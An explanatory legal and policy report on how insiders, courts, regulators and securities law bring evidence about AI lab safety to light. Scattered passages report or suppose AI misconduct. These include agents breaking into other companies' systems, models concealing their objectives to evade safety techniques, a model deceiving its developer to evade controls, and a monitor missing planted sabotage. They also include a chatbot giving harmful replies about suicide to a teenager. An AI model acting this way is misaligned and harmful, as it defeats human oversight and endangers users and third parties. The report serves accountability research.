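The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids hindering anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. The SEC can penalise a company for imposing an agreement that restricts such contact, even if nobody stayed silent because of it. The agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had discouraged staff from going to regulators.

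Employees can't sue under Rule 21F-17 themselves, but if they have already reported to the SEC, the Dodd-Frank Act lets them sue over retaliation and recover double back pay. The SEC also pays awards of 10% to 30% of what it collects when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Outsiders can qualify, so an assessor or academic could in principle receive an award. No comparable award exists for reporting a danger that has not misled investors.

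### Broader protection in Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, shareholders and former workers who learned of a breach of EU law through their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Insiders can report within their company or directly to an authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a dedicated reporting channel in November 2025.

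The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that ignored a serious danger might be breaking the law. The EU Whistleblower Directive also covers reasonable suspicions about likely future breaches. If an employer penalises a whistleblower, it must prove that it did so for a reason other than the report, and it cannot use a confidentiality agreement as a defence.

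The directive also protects people who go to the press if they first reported to an authority and it failed to act within three months, or six in some cases. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. Most lab employees work in the United States, though, where a court would not order a lab to rehire someone because of an EU directive.

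Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who make disclosures they reasonably believe are in the public interest and tend to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety. A future danger counts if it is "likely", but it is uncertain how a tribunal would apply that word to a small chance of an enormous disaster.

British law protects workers who take a concern to their employer, a lawyer or an official on a government list who is responsible for the matter. As of 2025 the list included the Health and Safety Executive and the data protection regulator, but no body whose main job was AI safety. A worker who goes to a newspaper is protected only if they believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably and do not seek personal gain. Usually they must also have raised the matter with the employer or a listed official first, or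 have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal can award unlimited compensation to a worker dismissed for making a protected disclosure, and contract terms that forbid such disclosures are void.

### Five people with the same evidence

Suppose a lab's monitor misses most planted attempts at sabotage, and five people who know this reasonably believe that the model could escape control and cause a catastrophe. The lab may have broken no law, but if it has publicly claimed that the monitor works well, that claim would be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53.

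| Insider | Report to a regulator about a lawful danger | Report to a regulator about the false claim | Disclosure to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-team employee in California | SB 53 protects the report | SB 53 and California's general law protect it | No protection |
| Engineer on another team in California | Probably no protection | California's general law protects it; so does Sarbanes-Oxley if a listed lab misled investors | No protection |
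| Contracted assessor in California | Probably no protection against the lab | Immunity from trade secret claims; perhaps Sarbanes-Oxley if a listed lab misled investors | Only what the contract allows |
| Former employee in California | No clear protection | Immunity from trade secret claims; SEC rules if the lab misled investors | No protection for confidential information |
| Researcher in London | British law protects it if the regulator is on the list and responsible for the matter | The same, and a breach of American law counts | British law may protect it if the researcher meets the conditions |

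An assessor usually works for an organisation separate from the lab, and California's general whistleblower law should stop that organisation from punishing the assessor for reporting a suspected crime at the lab. But the lab could still withdraw the assessor's access, which might end the assessment.

A former employee has no job to lose but may still hold shares and be bound by a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 does not say whether its protection continues after someone leaves. Courts are reluctant to enforce agreements that hide crimes from the authorities, but that helps less when the dangerous conduct is legal. Someone who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, as Kokotajlo did, can still criticise the lab using public facts.

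Going to the attorney general first would not make it safe for the four people in California to talk to a reporter later, even if the attorney general had done nothing for a year. American labour law protects employees who discuss their pay and working conditions with reporters, but usually not those who discuss a model's danger to the public. In practice, their main protection is the reporter's promise of anonymity.

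### The bill before Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would help the engineer and the former employee most. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or supervisors and colleagues who can investigate.

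A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the whistleblower into private arbitration first.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill as S. 1792 in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has a matching bill, H.R. 3460. A year later, the tracking site BillTrack50 listed seven Senate sponsors but no action since the bill went to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. None of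 these appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed by the start of January 2027 will lapse.

Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and a partner think tank in July 2026, support the bill but want to close several gaps. One gap is that the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work, and a lab does not pay the employees of an outside evaluator it contracts. These evaluators may be the first to see that a lab has reported its test results selectively, so Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

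They would also add breaches of state AI law, since states have moved faster than Congress. A California engineer who reports a breach of SB 53 is already protected under state law, so this change would matter most to independent contractors and to employees in states with weaker laws.

Their strongest criticism is of the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A company could argue that almost any response was appropriate. The phrase has a sensible purpose, because every frontier model poses some danger and a lab may already be dealing with it. But an employee who spots a danger often can't see everything the company is doing about it, and under this test the employee would bear the risk of misjudging the company's response.

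The bill also does not specify whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for Anthropic engineers that put median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for one year would be $480,000 to $620,000, roughly a year's total pay. The larger loss would be equity due to vest in later years, which could be worth far more if the share price had risen. Listing also matters because employees of a public company can eventually sell vested shares on the market, whereas those at a private lab often have to wait for a sale the company organises.

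The bill makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against a protected report, but it does not penalise a lab for using them to frighten staff. Gitau and colleagues suggest a ban on this, modelled on Rule 21F-17. They also want help for employees whose right to stay in the United States depends on their job, including permission to work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. Their other proposals include court orders that preserve a job during a case, protection for people who refuse unlawful instructions, and fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under California's general law.

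### Employers' objections

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed SB 53, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported the bill. These positions applied to the whole bill, which included publication requirements as well as whistleblower protections. Employers generally have more specific concerns about whistleblower protection.

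A poor performer who expects to lose their job could file a report first and then claim retaliation. The 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues want in the federal bill would make this easier. But the employer could rebut the presumption with records showing that the performance problems began before the report, and a large lab should have such records.

Employers also worry about false alarms, since laws based on reasonable belief protect people who turn out to be wrong. Frivolous suits were less common in healthcare, where whistleblowers could earn the largest rewards, which is somewhat reassuring. But a warning about what a model might do is much harder to confirm or dismiss than a claim of healthcare fraud, which an investigator can check by comparing a hospital's bills with its treatment records.

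The most serious objection is that a report could expose valuable secrets or help someone misuse a model. This objection is weak against confidential reports to officials, which federal trade secret law already allows when someone suspects a violation of law. It is much stronger against disclosure to the press, because a newspaper can't take back what it has published. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that directly protecting people who go public would be unprecedented in the United States. They would allow it only if other channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, and never for classified information.

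## Records obtained through courts, regulators and securities law

A court or regulator can demand a company's records even if no insider will risk their job to share them. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can use discovery to make the other hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and produce employees to testify under oath. A company that defies a court order risks penalties for contempt, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury.

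Discovery can reveal what people at a company knew, when they knew it and what they chose to do about it, which tests of the product can't. A smoking machine could measure the tar from a light cigarette, but it could not show whether the manufacturer expected smokers to inhale more tar than the machine measured.

The public usually sees much less than the lawyers do. Protective orders often bar the parties from using confidential documents outside the case. A document generally becomes public only if someone files it openly, uses it as an exhibit at trial or persuades the judge to unseal it.

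### The tobacco files

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the big cigarette companies in August 1994, three months after the leaked Brown & Williamson papers reached Stanton Glantz. They accused the companies of deceiving the public and wanted to recover the cost of treating smokers. Their lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages of documents over nearly four years.

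The companies withheld many other documents as confidential communications with their lawyers. The law protects such communications unless a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The Minnesota judge found that this exception applied and ordered the release of about 39,000 documents. In April 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained them and put them online.

The case settled in May 1998, shortly before the jury was due to decide it. The companies agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion and to open their files to the public at depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. That November, a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to post documents online as well. Researchers can now search millions of these documents in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. Without those terms, most of the evidence would probably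 have stayed private.

The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in September 1999 under the federal racketeering law, which covers organised patterns of fraud. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public about disease, addiction and other matters. She also found that they had marketed light cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers would compensate by inhaling more. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The companies' court-ordered corrections did not begin to appear in newspapers until November 2017.

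Kessler's judgment is stronger evidence than the archive alone. A researcher searching millions of documents can pick out the most damaging ones, but Kessler heard the companies' witnesses and explanations before deciding what the documents meant.

### Vioxx and Avandia

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of patients and families sued, and their lawyers obtained Merck's internal files. In April 2008 the medical journal JAMA published two studies based on those files.

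Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal examined two trials in which Merck had given Vioxx to people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory. In April 2001 the company's own analysis, which included everyone who had entered the trials, found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on the drug and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo, about three times the risk. Three months later Merck gave the FDA an analysis that counted only deaths during treatment or shortly afterwards. It showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, which made the danger look much smaller. The two analyses can't have covered exactly the same period, since the second found more placebo deaths despite using a narrower method.

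In the other study, Joseph Ross and co-authors found documents showing that Merck staff or hired writers prepared articles and then recruited academics as authors. Half of the 72 review articles they examined disclosed neither Merck's sponsorship nor any payment to the author.

Merck disputed both studies, and their authors had worked as paid consultants for the people suing the company. That is a reason to check which documents they chose, but the death counts came from Merck. The April 2001 analysis was important because it showed that Merck had already done the calculation, a fact no outsider could have learned by testing the drug.

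A settlement can open a continuing source of data, as one did for Avandia, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued the company for hiding unfavourable trials in children of a different drug, the antidepressant Paxil. That August, GlaxoSmithKline settled by paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its trial results online.

The cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used those summaries to study Avandia. In May 2007 they combined 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Only about six per 1,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks during these short trials, so the estimate meant two or three more per 1,000. GlaxoSmithKline had found an increase of about 31% in its own combined analysis, which it gave to the FDA in 2006.

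The result was fragile because Nissen and Wolski had only 158 heart attacks to analyze and left out trials in which nobody had one. Critics who included those trials found smaller increases that could have been due to chance. In a large GlaxoSmithKline-sponsored trial reported in 2009, Avandia did not significantly increase heart attacks, though it did increase heart failure. The FDA severely restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a second team re-examined that trial. A 2020 BMJ study that used individual patients' data estimated the increase in heart attacks at about 17%, but the confidence interval included no increase.

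Researchers could raise a serious warning from the posted summaries, but they needed individual patients' records to settle the size of the risk. Thirteen years after the first analysis, it was still uncertain. A similar settlement with an AI lab might require it to post the results of every safety test, including failed ones. Outsiders could then check for selective reporting, but they would still need transcripts to judge whether the tests had measured the right thing.

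### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Lawsuits against AI companies have produced many allegations, some exhibits and testimony, and very few findings about safety. Allegations, which appear in a complaint, are only what one side says it can prove. Exhibits are documents, though the parties may disagree about what they mean. Testimony is a witness's account under oath, and a finding is what a judge or jury decides after weighing the other three.

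Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI was about whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission, but it also produced testimony about safety reviews. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition shown in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release. She answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

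Murati's sworn testimony bears directly on OpenAI's claim that it reviews its models internally before releasing them, and she took part in the conversation she describes. But she now runs a competing AI company, and her answer concerns what Altman told her. It does not establish that the model skipped the review or that it was unsafe.

Keach Hagey had told a similar story about GPT-4 Turbo in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. Her article may not be independent support, because much of what OpenAI's directors had heard about Altman came from Murati. Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo on Altman's conduct came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved. The review board's own records, or the lawyers who supposedly gave the clearance, would provide better support.

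Musk lost the $150 billion case described in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) because he had sued too late. The jury did not decide who was right, so OpenAI's victory does not contradict Murati's testimony, but no court has ruled on that testimony either.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Families have also sued chatbot makers over suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead because the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death or whether its safeguards were adequate.

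The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They had found months of his conversations with ChatGPT and quoted them in the complaint. According to the family, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times and OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, yet nothing stopped the conversations. They also alleged that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of the model, GPT-4o.

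OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards and that the complaint quoted the conversations without important context. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between. Only someone who reads the transcripts in order can tell how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI filed the fuller transcripts under seal.

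On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The admission applies to the product in general, and no court needs to confirm it. It also suggests why short tests might miss the problem.

| Evidence | Status | Safety claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Sworn testimony, with no finding | OpenAI's internal board reviews models before release |
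| ChatGPT repeatedly discussed suicide with Adam Raine | Conversations quoted in a complaint, with the fuller record sealed | ChatGPT directs people in crisis to help |
| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests | Allegation in the same complaint, supported by earlier press reports | OpenAI tests its models properly before release |
| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | OpenAI's public admission | The safeguards work in ordinary use |
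| Character.AI's chatbot contributed to Sewell Setzer's death | Allegation, settled before trial | The platform is safe for teenagers |

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A regulator can demand records before anyone sues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) first reported the story in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

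Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received such demands too, but the agency did not name them.

In consumer protection cases, the FTC must use a civil investigative demand instead of an ordinary subpoena. According to the FTC (2025), such a demand can require written answers as well as documents and testimony. The agency can therefore ask an AI lab to explain how its monitoring works even if no existing document does so. A company that objects can ask the full commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

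The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. An advertisement falsely claiming that a chatbot blocks harmful requests could easily qualify. A catastrophic risk rating deep in a technical report is a harder case, since few consumers read it or choose a product because of it. Even without a misleading statement, the agency can act against "unfair" practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

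The public will see little of what the companies hand over. FTC investigations are generally non-public until the agency files a complaint, although it can confirm that an investigation exists. The *Confidentiality* section of the U.S. Code that covers the FTC has long exempted compelled material from freedom of information requests. Outsiders therefore can't check Anthropic's publications against its answers, the way Turner's team checked publications against the FDA's files.

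If the FTC files a complaint, the public can read its accusations. If the company then settles, it can do so without admitting liability, and the FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment. The FTC can publish more when it uses a separate power to study an industry. It used that power in September 2025 to order seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots.

Curi thinks the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The Trump administration and Anthropic were already in court over military use of Anthropic's models. But the FTC had sent OpenAI the same kind of document demand, so the case for bias is incomplete. The documents would be just as useful as evidence whatever the agency's motives.

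### Brussels, Sacramento and Congress

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

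Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their agents. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, according to The Next Web's October report on the inquiry. The exemption makes sense for a model that stays in a laboratory, but much less sense for one that breaks into another company's computers. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have no power over a test in which a model misbehaved, even if it had full powers over that model after release.

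Under SB 53, a developer must normally report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

The definition is also narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, may therefore go unreported, so a summary in 2027 could be empty even if something serious had happened.

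Congress can be more open. Its committees can compel documents and testimony, usually hold their hearings in public, and can publish what they receive without the company's consent, as the House committee did with the tobacco papers. In September 2026 the Senate began an inquiry into that year's agent incidents. A letter from a single member creates no legal duty to answer, though it can create political pressure, as Representative Casar's questions to Anthropic did.

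Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares three proposals that would give the US government regular access to frontier labs:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a lab releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs. It would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

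Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The greatest weakness in METR's position at Anthropic is that the lab can dismiss it. An evaluator that a lab could not dismiss would fix this, but would not by itself give the public more information. Bank examiners, for example, have similar powers and keep most of their findings confidential.

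| Source of evidence | What officials can get | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Documents, written answers and testimony | Any complaint, settlement or final order |
| European Commission | Documents and access to the model | Formal decisions, without trade secrets |
| SB 53 incident reports | The developer's account of a critical incident | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
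| Congressional inquiry | Documents and testimony | Hearings, reports and whatever the committee releases |
| Proposed federal evaluators | Regular access to labs and models | Whatever the final law requires them to publish |

### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law, by contrast, requires the company to publish its disclosures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains the prospectus for its sale of shares. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

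In its S-1, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes more specific warnings. Anthropic says Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work, introduce vulnerabilities or affect the training of later models. Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

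The statement about measurement is the most useful for checking other safety claims. Anthropic's August risk report relied heavily on the fact that staff had looked for misalignment and found none. If the company becomes less able to measure alignment, the same result next year will be weaker evidence.

Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". They are using different standards, since the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers have said in public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document covers dangers to shareholders at length but hardly mentions dangers to everyone else. He wants AI companies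 to publish a second prospectus for the public.

The prospectus's cover states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The document carries weight because of the threat of lawsuits.

### Misleading investors and building an unsafe system

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove the company intended to deceive them. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about anything that matters to a reasonable investor.

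Many safety claims are opinions, such as the claim that a risk is low. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Suppose a prospectus said, "We believe our monitoring is effective", but left out that managers had just seen the monitor miss most planted attacks. Investors could have a good legal claim even if the managers sincerely believed the statement.

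A risk warning can also mislead investors if it presents a problem as possible when the company knows it has already occurred. In 2018 Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, told investors that security flaws might harm its business, when it already knew of one that had exposed users' data on its Google+ network. An appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If Anthropic had already measured a serious decline in its ability to test alignment when it sold its shares, a warning that the ability "may decline" would be open to the same complaint. No public evidence shows that it had measured such a decline.

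None of this proves that a system is safe. If a company accurately warned of a catastrophe and one occurred, it would not have misled its investors. It could, however, owe them a great deal for falsely describing a safeguard, even on a harmless model. Damages depend on investors' losses, so they exclude harm to people who own no shares.

Securities suits are also a poor way to start an investigation. Federal law generally halts discovery until a judge rules that the complaint is strong enough to proceed, so investors need good evidence before they can demand more from the company. They often get that initial evidence from journalists or former employees.

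### Missing records and late answers

AI labs could use legal privilege to withhold a good deal of evidence. If lawyers direct the review of an incident, the company may claim that their communications are privileged, although it can't hide the underlying facts or the transcripts by sending them to a lawyer. Privilege could also make Murati's testimony hard to check, because the best evidence of whether OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model would be their advice, which the company could probably refuse to hand over.

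Companies also destroy records, sometimes through routine deletion. In the racketeering case, a judge ordered the tobacco companies in 1999 to keep relevant documents, but Philip Morris went on deleting emails more than 60 days old for at least two years. Kessler fined the company and its parent $2.75 million in 2004.

Courts can order AI labs to preserve their logs of user conversations and disclose them to opposing parties. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this harmed users' privacy. The general obligation ended that September. The judge later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million anonymised conversations. That sample could reveal a lot about how safeguards perform in ordinary use, but the publishers are allowed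 to use it only for their copyright case.

The time it takes for a record to become public depends largely on who holds it:

| Record or event | Date | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies' earliest joint planning | December 1953 | Files opened in 1998 | About 45 years |
| Merck's analysis of deaths on Vioxx | April 2001 | JAMA study in April 2008 | 7 years |
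| Altman's alleged statement about skipping review | 2023 | Press report in 2025, sworn testimony in May 2026 | 2 to 3 years |
| Adam Raine's last conversations with ChatGPT | April 2025 | Complaint in August 2025 | 4 months |

The Raine family could publish quickly because they had the conversations themselves. Everyone else had to wait for a company to lose a legal dispute over its records. Anthropic released three successive versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026, so after even a two-year wait, a finding that a model's safeguards were inadequate could arrive when nobody uses the model anymore. The delay matters little for claims about a lab's conduct, such as whether it skipped a test, because the answer stays the same however late the records arrive.
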